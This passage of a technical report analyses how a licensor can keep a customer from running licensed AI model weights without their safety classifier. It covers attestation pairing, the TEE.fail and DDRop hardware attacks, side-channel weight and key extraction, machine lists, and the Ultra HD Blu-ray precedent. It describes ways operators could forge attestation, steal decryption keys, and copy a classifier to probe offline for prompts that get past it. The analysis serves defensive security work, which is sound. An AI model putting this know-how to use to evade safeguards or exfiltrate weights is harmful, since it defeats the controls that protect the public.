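To prevent this, the two programs can each create a key pair inside their own TEE and exchange public keys. Each then requests an attestation report that includes a hash of the licensor's random number, the program's role, its own public key and its partner's public key:

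model's report: H(n || "model" || M || C)

classifier's report: H(n || "classifier" || C || M)

Here n is the random number, M is the model server's public key and C is the classifier's. The programs send the keys with the reports so that the licensor can recompute each hash. The licensor then checks that each program listed the other's key as its partner's.

For example, let M be 31 and C be 58. An operator that wants to sit between the programs has to give both of them the operator's own key, say 77.

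| Situation | Model's own key | Model's partner | Classifier's own key | Classifier's partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 31 | 58 | 58 | 31 | Licensor releases the key |
| Operator in between | 31 | 77 | 58 | 77 | Licensor refuses |

The operator can't pass off 77 as the classifier's key, because the approved classifier creates its own key and puts it in its report. After launch, the model server accepts only verdicts signed with the private key that matches 58, so changing the network route later can only cause an outage. The software must also refuse to release an answer without a verdict, as described in the section on Azure's filter.

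Pairing adds some work when several model servers share a classifier. With four servers, the classifier's report has to cover four partner keys. If the classifier restarts and creates a new key, all four servers have to pair with it again. Running the classifier in the same virtual machine as the model avoids this work.

The pair check also depends on private keys staying inside the machines that created them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented a relay attack, in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's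 Private Processing.

The protocol checks a server's software but not its location, so a key stolen from one machine running the approved classifier could be enough to impersonate the classifier on another. A licensor can reduce this risk by also specifying which physical machines may form a pair.

### What TEE.fail recovered

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access forge a processor's attestation report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes observing the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

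The attack affects AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors, including a newer feature of these processors that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. That feature doesn't hide the memory from somebody watching the physical connection.

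On Intel servers, the researchers recovered a key that Intel certifies for each machine and that is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel rated the machines fully up to date, so a licensor that refused outdated firmware would still have trusted them. With the key, the researchers could sign a report with any contents on any computer.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. In the narrower AMD demonstration, the researchers extracted signing keys that an ordinary encryption program was using inside a confidential virtual machine.

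A forged Intel report would be enough to obtain a licensed model's weights. It could contain the approved measurement, the right random number and the operator's own public key. The report would pass the key service's checks, and the service would use that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. The operator could then run the model without any of the required safeguards.

Requiring a GPU report should have been a second obstacle, but NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so Chuang and colleagues could present a report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They tested this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, built with dstack, a tool for running software in confidential virtual machines. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

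Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes the researchers as saying they didn't "even own a GPU to begin with" and notes that they attacked their own copies of the services, not the live ones. This is good evidence that the verification fails, though it doesn't show that any operator has used the attack.

Tying the GPU's report to the virtual machine would have prevented an operator from borrowing a report from another machine's GPU. It would not have protected licensed weights from a forged processor report, because the software that decrypts the weights runs on the processor. An operator that can pose as that software receives the key before the GPU is involved. NVIDIA could add the missing link between the reports, but the way Intel's chips encrypt memory is what makes the processor report forgeable.

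### Why deterministic encryption leaks

Server processors encrypt protected memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value, or ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats.

Suppose a classifier writes "allow" or "block" to the same address after every request. "Allow" might always appear outside the chip as 3C and "block" as 9F. An observer who sends one harmless prompt and one that the classifier is sure to block learns what each value means, and can then read every later verdict without breaking the encryption.

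A cryptographic key can leak in a similar way, because many programs process a key in small pieces. A 4-bit piece has only 16 possible values. If the memory traffic depends on the piece, an observer who can tell the 16 cases apart learns those 4 bits. A 256-bit key has 64 such pieces. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation by matching repeated ciphertexts.

Randomised encryption prevents this by mixing in a new value at each write, so "allow" looks different every time. The processor must then store or track those extra values. Intel's original SGX, on personal computers, used a stronger method for a small protected area of a few hundred megabytes. Server chips have to protect as much as a terabyte, and Intel chose a method with less overhead for them. Intel has told the researchers it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

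Software can partly compensate by adding its own changing values. The researchers suggest storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that no encrypted block repeats. This doubles the memory needed, so 500 gigabytes of weights would take up a terabyte. A licensor could apply it only to the small part of memory that handles keys, where the overhead is negligible.

That would protect the licensor's own keys but not Intel's certified key, which is in Intel's software. Protecting only Intel's key would not be enough either, because Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system, by taking a key from the application without touching Intel's attestation software. The licensor and Intel would both have to harden their programs. The weights can also leak through other routes, which the next section covers.

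WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed the month before TEE.fail, exploited the same weakness on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. WireTap let attackers forge SGX reports and, according to the essay by Ritual's engineer, cost under $1,000 and took under 45 minutes. Battering RAM affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel said both attacks were specific to its 3rd generation Xeon platforms, so a licensor could have hoped to avoid them by requiring newer machines. That requirement would not stop TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

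In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues demonstrated a newer attack that uses a different weakness. A device costing about $160 in parts could make a server silently lose some of its writes to memory, so the processor would read old data as if it were current. Randomised encryption alone wouldn't stop this, because the old data is properly encrypted. The processor would need proof that its memory contents are up to date, just as a verifier needs proof that an attestation report is current.

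DDRop demonstrates two attacks on Intel's TDX. In the first, an attacker starts a virtual machine and gives it the measurement of an approved one, so the hardware signs a valid report for the wrong software. In the second, the attacker puts someone else's running virtual machine into debug mode, reads its memory and restores its original state, leaving its attestation status unchanged. Checking the debug field once at launch is otherwise sufficient, but it does not protect against the second attack.

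Intel offers a stronger memory-integrity mode that stops the debug-mode attack but not the forged measurement. Checking the memory's speed wouldn't help either, because DDRop works at full speed. Earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, which an owner might notice.

### Physical access and the vendors' reply

Intel responded that TEE.fail falls outside what its products promise to prevent and that the research did not change its position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, used with technologies such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

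The reply is reasonable for a server in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards, cameras and access controls make it hard for outsiders to reach. Stronger memory protection would also make every server more expensive, though most owners have no reason to attack their own. Intel told Goodin that adding it would mean significant trade-offs in the total cost of ownership.

It is a poor fit for a server in a customer's own building. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the host's operating system, and this customer already has both. The customer also doesn't have to get equipment past security or finish before anyone notices, so the published estimates of time on site, which range from three minutes in Goodin's article to about fifteen in the essay by Ritual's engineer, matter little here.

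Besides the equipment, an operator would have to pay for skilled people and perhaps several spare servers. Even if the total came to a few hundred thousand dollars, it would be a small fraction of what a company spends to train a leading model, so cost alone is unlikely to deter an operator that wants the weights.

Goodin argues that the chip makers don't state prominently enough that they exclude physical attacks. He quotes NVIDIA material that promises protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers", although NVIDIA's reference design excludes physical attacks. He also found an Anthropic post describing protections against physical attacks. HD Moore, a security researcher, told Goodin that customers running such systems on their own premises may not realise that these attacks are out of scope. A licensor should therefore rely on the published threat model rather than the marketing.

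A software flaw can produce the same false reports. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that redirects the memory traffic of the chip's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The security processor passes its start-up checks, but important memory protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge valid reports. The attack needs no physical access, so locks and guards don't stop an administrator who can carry it out remotely.

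### Lists of known machines

A stolen key can be used to sign a report on any computer, so a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel chip can be fooled with a key from the least protected one. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as a machine in a reputable data centre. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting reports from any chip that isn't on a list of known machines.

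Google now publishes such a list for its own cloud. Each Intel report comes with a certificate that identifies the processor's platform. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a verifier can look up that identity in a public registry, which gives the host machine's location and the date Google last renewed the machine's certificates. The Intel report also includes a hash that ties it to one customer's virtual machine, so an operator can't substitute a report from another virtual machine.

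Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in TEEs, has added the check to its verification software. Flashbots says users can now tell whether a service runs in a Google data centre or potentially in "someone's basement", but it would prefer a method that works for any hosting provider.

Intel is developing a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format, but was still a draft as of July 2026. Verifiers have to decide for themselves whose signatures to trust, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods.

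Five years is too long for a licensor to rely on one statement. If a customer moves its server from a guarded data centre to an unguarded office after two months, the statement stays valid for another 58 months. Someone who buys the machine second-hand could also present the old statement, unless the machine's identity had been reset. A licensor could ask for a new statement every month, or keep its own list of machines and remove each one as soon as it moves.

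*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, the security chip described in the first section, to show that the virtual machine and the module are in the same chassis. This would prevent an operator from combining valid reports from different machines. The proposal relies on the data centre's owner to protect the hardware. An industry alliance of the same name sends witnesses to check machines in person. zkVerify (2025), which took part, reports that the first check covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb.

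These lists don't protect licensed weights from a licensee that attacks its own listed machines. Suppose a bank runs a licensed model on ten servers in its own building, and the licensor lists all ten. A stranger with an eleventh server can't obtain the key to the weights. But if the bank extracts the signing key from one of its ten, the reports it forges carry the identity of a listed machine. An ownership statement doesn't help either, because the machine does belong to the bank.

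A list is still worth keeping in this case. It narrows the possible attackers from anyone with a suitable server to one customer with ten machines, and it lets the licensor cut that customer off after discovering a leak. A request for the key while the same machine is apparently already running would also be suspicious, but the bank could avoid this by sending its forged report at the next scheduled restart, so that the licensor would see only one ordinary request.

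### Guarded sites

The licensor can make the list much more useful by requiring that listed machines stay where the customer can't open them. A bank that wants a private server could put it in a locked cage at an independent data centre and connect to it over a private line. The bank would still have its own hardware, but the data centre's staff would control physical access. The licensor should also check that the bank's technicians can't enter the cage alone to replace a disk.

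This arrangement moves trust to the data centre, whose staff could accept a bribe. A government could also order the company that runs it to grant access. These risks are smaller than the risk of giving the machine to the party with the strongest reason to attack it, and the licensor can choose a site in a country whose legal system it trusts. However, an outside site is unsuitable for some defence ministries and hospitals, which need the server in their own building.

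Seals, cameras and sensors that detect an open case can discourage tampering at a customer's site, but they often reveal it too late. If the licensor inspects the seals every 90 days and the customer opens the server the day after a visit, the weights could be in use elsewhere for almost three months before anyone looks. A sensor that erases the key when the case opens would act in time if the customer couldn't disable it first. Cirrascale's claim that its server shuts down and marks itself after a violation would be more reassuring if someone with DDRop's equipment tested it publicly.

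### Encrypted links and newer chips

Newer GPUs protect more of the weights' path. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the technology's cost and speed, explains that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. According to the study, the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those too.

These changes stop an operator from reading weights on a cable between GPUs, which makes Blackwell a better choice than the H100 for a model that needs several GPUs. They don't stop TEE.fail or DDRop, because both attack the processor's memory. An operator that forges a processor report can also put itself at one end of the encrypted link, where it can read everything.

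Chip makers have made only limited changes since the disclosure. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes collecting evidence from the processor and the GPU separately. A licensor should therefore ask NVIDIA whether its current reports identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving, and test the answer by presenting a report from a second server.

*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that Intel will retire SGX in favour of TDX and add trusted I/O, which is meant to extend a virtual machine's protection to attached devices such as GPUs. Trusted I/O could help tie the GPU to the CPU. Retiring SGX means Intel needs a new way to sign TDX reports, because the current method relies on a program that SGX protects. Neither change would by itself make memory encryption random or detect lost writes.

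AMD has shown that it can design a product to resist physical attacks. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reproduces a November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant chips in AMD's Versal line. However, those chips are for specialised embedded systems and are separate from the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines.

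A licensor that has to put a server in a customer's own building in late 2026 therefore can't rely on attestation to keep that customer from running the weights without safeguards. Pairing the reports, listing the machine and sealing the case make an attack harder, but the customer can still open the server. If the model would be dangerous without its classifier, the licensor should insist on a guarded site or offer a weaker model.

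## Weights and keys exposed through side channels

Through a side channel, an operator can learn about the data inside a genuine chip from its timing, memory traffic or power use while the approved software runs as the licensor intended. The operator doesn't have to forge an attestation report and use it to request a key from the licensor, which would leave a record. Some side channels need only administrator rights on the host, while others need physical access. Attestation detects neither kind, because nothing the chip measures has changed. Encrypting memory doesn't prevent these leaks because it doesn't hide everything that matters about the memory.

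An operator with readable weights can run the model without the licensed server or its safeguards. The licensor can stop future key releases by withdrawing the software image or striking the machine off its list, but the copy needs no further key, and the operator can duplicate or sell it. Bypassing a classifier, by contrast, gives the operator unfiltered answers from one server, and a licensor that finds out can refuse the next key renewal.

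Anthropic says its stricter security standard concentrates on weights because a thief would have lasting, unrestricted access to them, enough for the long exchanges the company considers most dangerous. The refusals trained into the weights would probably not stop the thief, since Anthropic expects that fine-tuning could easily bypass or remove them.

### HyperTheft's substitute models

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that encrypted memory can reveal what a neural network does. The attack relies on deterministic encryption, which produces the same ciphertext each time the same value is written to the same address. Neural networks often write the same value repeatedly, partly because many of them replace every negative result with zero. If a network calculates −3.2 and then −0.7 for the same address, it writes zero both times and the ciphertext stays the same. If the next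 result is 1.4, the ciphertext changes. Because these results depend on the weights, so does the pattern of repeated ciphertexts.

That pattern contains too little information to work out each weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to read the pattern and generate weights for a substitute model that does the same job. They trained this network on models of their own, and for a task with two possible answers, it needed only one observation of the target.

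The targets were small networks that classified images or predicted stock prices. With two image categories, the substitutes were right 77% to 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. With ten categories, a single simple substitute was right 68% to 73% of the time, but a vote among 21 of them was right 91% to 94% of the time. The largest target was a vision transformer, an image model built somewhat like a language model. The researchers generated only its attention layers, which relate parts of the input to each other, and treated the other layers as public.

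*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the host, can read its encrypted memory, and knows what kind of input the network takes. For every target except the vision transformer, the researchers simulated the tool that collects the ciphertexts because the real one did not yet run with AMD's current firmware. The paper adds that an AMD patch can block the other collection technique, and that an attacker would need physical access to see the same ciphertexts on Intel's SGX.

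HyperTheft extracted model weights only in a loose sense, because the weights it generates differ from the originals. The security blog Unmitigated Risk nonetheless lists it in a timeline as having extracted them. Choosing between two kinds of image is also far simpler than writing an answer to any question, so the result is weak evidence about whether anyone could copy a large language model this way.

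Such a leak may matter more for the safety classifier, which also makes a two-way choice and is usually much smaller than the model it guards. An operator with a rough copy of the classifier could search for prompts that get past it without sending any to the licensed server, so the server's logs would show no failed attempts. Yuan and colleagues did not test text classifiers, but a licensor should protect the classifier's weights as carefully as the model's.

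### Later results on language models

Side-channel attacks on language models have mostly recovered prompts and answers. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed prompts from inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Before a model can process a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The host can't read the table, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer reads, and the order of those reads identifies the words. The reconstructed prompts scored 91.5% for similarity to the originals with Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Google's Gemma 3.

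The attack runs entirely in software and worked on three generations of Intel server processors. Hornetz and colleagues explain that a confidential GPU doesn't protect against it because the tokenizer runs on the main processor before the GPU starts work.

Two other studies found similar leaks from models on local machines. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes recovering answers with 94.8% similarity from traces of the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers recovered the secret word in 88.7% of 1,024 test prompts by measuring electromagnetic signals from a device running a language model.

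These leaks are serious for a hospital whose model runs in someone else's data centre, but they reveal little to an operator that is also the end user, because it wrote the prompts and received the answers.

Park and colleagues recovered a network's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) by timing individual instructions inside Intel's SGX. Their accuracy ranged from 93.6% to 97.3%, depending on the software library. An architecture is a commercial secret and can help with other attacks, but the model does not work without its weights.

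*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered the weights themselves from the memory accesses of smaller neural networks in a TEE. It compares this attack with an older method that needs about 100 queries per weight, even in simple classifiers. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion weights would take 100 trillion queries, or about 27,000 years at 10 million a day. The newer attack is more efficient but still far from being demonstrated on a large language model.

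The most thorough test of how weight extraction scales is *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026). Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker who measures a chip's power use with no noise, which is impossible in practice, and counted how many measurements the attacker would need to build a copy that performs about as well as the original.

| Target | Layers | Noise-free measurements needed |
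|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (AES, a standard cipher) | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an older image classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an older image classifier | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Recovering the exact weights is harder still, and took more than 150,000 measurements even for simple networks. One reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8. An attacker who sees only the result can't tell which weight produced it and has to wait for inputs that separate the two. The data passing through deeper layers also varies less, which leaves fewer differences to measure.

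With a realistic amount of noise, an attack using 12.24 million measurements of one image network correctly recovered only about a third of the first layer and under 2% of the second. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that their techniques are unlikely to scale to such models and that attackers would need new methods, not just better equipment. They did not test models that use integers, which may be easier targets, so a licensor that converts its weights to integers to save memory can't assume they would be as hard to extract.

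None of these studies extracted the full weights of a large language model from a processor or GPU. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistically deep trained network from the small devices they considered. This is encouraging, but few researchers have studied the relevant systems. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, reports that nobody has systematically studied the side channels specific to language models inside TEEs. NVIDIA's design does not address side channels, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that most of its GPU protection is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

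### A terabyte against 32 bytes

The operator already stores the encrypted weights, so it may need to extract only the key, which is far smaller. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of mid-2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, while a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes.

At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to leak. The table compares this with slower leaks.

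| Rate of leak | One terabyte of weights | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 32 millionths of a second |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years | 32 thousandths of a second |
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

A leak far too slow to expose the weights can therefore still expose the key. Part of the key can also be enough. An attacker who knows all but 20 of its bits has about a million possibilities left, which a computer can try almost instantly. Copied weights must be more accurate, as Yuan and colleagues point out, because a few errors in critical places can make a network useless.

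The key is exposed only while the software uses it, which is a little over eight minutes when loading a terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second. The software can then erase the key. But AES decrypts 16 bytes at a time, so the processor uses the key 62.5 billion times during that period, and the operator can restart the server to observe the loading again.

Hornetz and colleagues recovered an AES key from a TDX virtual machine running a version of AES that looks up values in tables. This version is a standard test for side channels because it is known to leak. Current server processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid those tables. The result shows that the host can observe enough to steal a key from software known to leak, but not whether it could steal one from a careful implementation.

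### Limits on outbound traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic said it was using the large size of its model weights as a defence, by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Its security system can also block unusual increases in traffic. The company called these controls preliminary, but expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, even for someone who had broken into much of the network. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

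Limits on outgoing data work because a language model's answers are small compared with its weights. Suppose a server sends out 40 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 10,000 tokens, and the limit is 50 kilobytes per second. An intruder using the spare 10 kilobytes per second would need more than three years to remove a terabyte. Rounding each 16-bit weight to 4 bits would cut the size to a quarter and the time to about nine and a half months, with some loss of quality. An intruder who also controls ten such servers could finish in a month, so the licensor has to limit the total as well as each server.

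Any such limit that lets the model reply at all would also let the key through, because a 32-byte key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, less than a line of an ordinary answer.

Anthropic can enforce traffic limits around its own servers because it controls the network there, but on licensed premises the operator controls the network and could remove the limits. A side channel doesn't use that network, because the operator makes the observations on its own host. Traffic limits on an operator's site therefore protect mainly against outsiders and individual employees, which is still useful if the operator is honest.

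Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its published list of these controls includes audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access, but does not explicitly include traffic limits. A licensor that wants traffic limits should write them into the contract.

### Protecting the key

Since the key is the easier target, the licensor could keep it in a separate device. Unmitigated Risk, a blog by someone who worked with hardware security modules for years, describes one such device. A hardware security module has its own processor and memory inside a tamper-resistant case. IBM's 4758, from the late 1990s, erased its keys if somebody opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. The blog argues that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is harder to defend because it shares caches and other parts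 of the processor with software it doesn't trust.

However, a module normally releases the key to the TEE at launch, so the key is in the processor's memory while the weights load. The module could keep the key and decrypt the weights itself, but that may be slow. At 10 megabytes per second, decrypting a terabyte would take nearly 28 hours after every restart. The decrypted weights would still end up in the processor and GPU.

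Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another option, in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the main processor just forwards encrypted data. This would protect the key from attacks like the one on TDX. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't work this way because it depends on a TEE in the main processor, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

Encrypting each site's copy with a different key limits the damage from a leaked key. If 200 customers hold the same encrypted file and one of them publishes the key, anyone who obtains any of the copies can read the weights. With separate keys, the published key opens only that customer's file. Encrypting 200 one-terabyte copies at 2 gigabytes per second takes only about 28 hours on one machine. But every file contains the same model, so a customer that extracts its own key can still read all the weights. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the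 old key still opens the old file.

### Reducing what leaks

Constant-time code takes the same steps and visits the same memory addresses whatever the secret is, so its timing and access patterns reveal nothing about the secret. AMD and Intel both recommend this approach. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) places such side channels outside the company's threat model and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack.

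Small components can realistically be hardened against side channels. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the tokenizer for Llama 3.2, which has a 128,000-token vocabulary, so that every lookup looks the same from outside, and found the slowdown acceptable. Code that decrypts the weights is also small enough to harden this way. A whole model server is much larger, and *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* notes that machine-learning libraries have been hardened less than cryptographic ones. *SNPeek* (2025) describes existing countermeasures for confidential virtual machines as either too specialised or too slow, and offers a tool for measuring leaks on AMD's chips. A licensor could run such measurements on each new image before approving it.

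Constant-time code doesn't stop repeated ciphertexts from leaking information. Neural networks perform nearly the same sequence of operations for every input, but HyperTheft still worked because the networks wrote repeated values to memory. Ciphertext hiding addresses this by stopping the host from reading encrypted memory. Intel's TDX, for example, returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read it. But TDXRay still succeeded on TDX because the host could tell which memory the software used. Hiding ciphertext from the host also doesn't stop physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

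Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results so that fewer values repeat. Neural networks tolerate small errors, but the licensor would have to confirm that the model and the classifier still behave as they did in testing.

Countermeasures can also fail later. Intel changed TDX to stop attackers from running a protected program one instruction at a time. *TDXploit* then used a flaw in that change to do so with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than without the countermeasure. A licensor that relies on such a fix needs a way to require newer firmware quickly.

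TDXRay causes unusually many interruptions and cache misses, so software inside the virtual machine can watch for these as signs of an attack. If they exceed a set threshold, the approved software could erase the key and weights. The threshold would be difficult to set, because a heavily loaded server may show similar signs and a false alarm would stop the model.

Some designs save money by keeping only part of a model inside the TEE and sending the heavy computation to an unprotected GPU, with the weights disguised before they leave the TEE. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports that the lightweight disguises used for language models share a weakness, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines flaws in a related approach. If a model would be dangerous without its classifier, the licensor should keep all its weights inside a TEE.

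### Marking each copy

The licensor can also give each customer a different version of the weights, with changes too small to affect the answers. Ten marks, each present or absent, are enough to distinguish 1,024 customers. If a stolen copy appears online, the licensor can identify the source from its records, which could support a lawsuit and deter a customer with a reputation to lose.

The licensor has to find a copy before it can check it for marks, and it can't examine one that an operator uses privately. Someone who plans to publish the weights could try to remove the marks by rounding the numbers or training the model further, and two customers can compare their copies to see where they differ. The licensor can make the marks harder to remove by repeating each one in many places, but it then has to check that every version still performs properly. Marks also require a separate encrypted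 file for each customer, which the licensor already has if it uses a different key for each site.

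## Blu-ray players and the limits of revocation

Film studios faced a similar problem before AI companies did. They wanted to sell discs that people could play but not copy on their own computers, even though a computer's owner controls everything on it. For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, they relied on Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs.

The industry consortium AACS-LA sets the rules for encrypting the discs. CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, says that a software player can get a licence only if hardware protects the video during playback, and that SGX was the only method available. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, research that van Schaik, Seto and colleagues disclosed in 2022, describes PowerDVD as the only software licensed to play these discs on a PC.

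| Model licence | Ultra HD Blu-ray on a PC |
|---|---|
| Licensor | The studios and AACS-LA |
| Operator and end user | The owner of the PC |
| Weights | The film |
| Required safeguards | The player's restrictions on copying |
| Key release | CyberLink's server sends the player its keys after SGX attestation |

CyberLink ran the key service, but the studios would lose most from a leak. CyberLink would have lost customers by setting a strict attestation policy, while a lax one mainly put the studios' films at risk. A licensor that lets a cloud company or reseller run its key service creates the same conflict of interest.

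### What the researchers recovered

Van Schaik and colleagues used a PC whose owner had never patched a processor flaw that had been public since 2018. They exploited the flaw to extract the key that signs the PC's attestation reports, which let them forge a report for any program. CyberLink's server could not distinguish their imitation from the real player and sent it the keys needed to play discs. They used these keys to play an unmodified disc in a free media player on a Linux computer without SGX. The keys would also have let them copy the film.

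Attestation did reveal the problem, because Intel's service reported the PC as out of date. CyberLink accepted it anyway.

The researchers' other target was Secret Network, the blockchain system mentioned earlier, which did require machines to be fully trusted. They bought a server with a flaw called ÆPIC Leak, which had been public since August 2022. Two months later, when code to exploit the flaw was also public, Intel's attestation service still rated the server as trusted. The server joined the network and received a 32-byte secret shared by every machine on it. The researchers extracted the secret and could have used it to decrypt all the network's private transactions.

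Secret Network relied on Intel's rating to keep out machines with known flaws, but the rating was months out of date. CyberLink chose to accept such machines. In both cases, an attacker needed only administrator rights on their own machine.

### Why a known flaw keeps passing attestation

SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, gives the dates for ÆPIC Leak.

| Date | Event |
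|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The flaw's discoverers tell Intel privately |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's service begins to reject some unpatched machines |
| January 2023 | Popular servers and desktops follow |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline, which it moved after hearing from the researchers |

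Several delays add up to this gap. Intel first has to write a fix for the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of software. An operating system can load the fix within days, but that doesn't change the attestation result, because the processor derives its signing key from the microcode version in place before the operating system starts. For attestation to reflect the fix, the machine needs new start-up firmware from its motherboard's manufacturer.

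That company has to test the firmware on each product, because a bad update can ruin a motherboard. Van Schaik and colleagues examined updates from six manufacturers for six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days from disclosure to cover half its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures exclude products that never received a fix. Owners then have to install the firmware themselves, and many never do.

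Intel therefore gave everyone a grace period before its service started reporting unpatched machines as out of date. Intel explains that immediate enforcement could have denied service to many people who had not had a chance to update. Some software companies wanted a shorter grace period or none at all, but the service could apply only one policy to all of them.

Intel sometimes extended the period. *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date*, a 2022 notice posted by Sahira_Intel on the company's forum, postponed enforcement of an earlier set of fixes from 19 July 2022 to a target of no later than 18 April 2023. The reasons were feedback from partners and faults on some products.

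### The default in 2026

Intel closed that service in April 2025. Verifiers now download signed reference data from Intel and check reports themselves, so each can choose its own grace period. An older Intel guide gives a delay of about six to eight weeks between disclosure and new default data, but Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* now gives 12 months.

Intel disclosed flaws in TDX on 10 February 2026. A licensor could ask for the stricter data that same day. If it didn't, its key service will not count the missing fixes against a machine until 10 February 2027. These fixes are easier to install than the old ones because they update a software module that some hosts can replace without restarting.

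A key service also has to fetch the data directly from Intel. Each set typically stays valid for 30 days, so an operator that supplies a saved copy could keep using the old set for most of a month after the rules change. After the TEE.fail disclosure, Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of forged reports, but warned that a verification tool with a saved copy of the old list would still accept them.

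### When the chip maker drops the feature

Intel also dropped SGX from new PCs. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (gHacks, January 2022) reported that Intel's documents for its 11th and 12th generation desktop processors listed SGX as deprecated. People who bought these PCs could not use them to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs they already owned.

CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers to keep a 7th- to 10th-generation processor. It also advises them to check that new versions of Windows or Intel's drivers still support SGX before updating, so the protection scheme had given honest customers a reason to put off updates.

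A model licence that names one kind of TEE could have the same effect. If the manufacturer retires that TEE, the licensor has to choose between supporting ageing machines and cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong. The licensor can avoid this by specifying in the licence what the hardware has to prove, and by testing a replacement before the old hardware loses support.

### Old images that still receive keys

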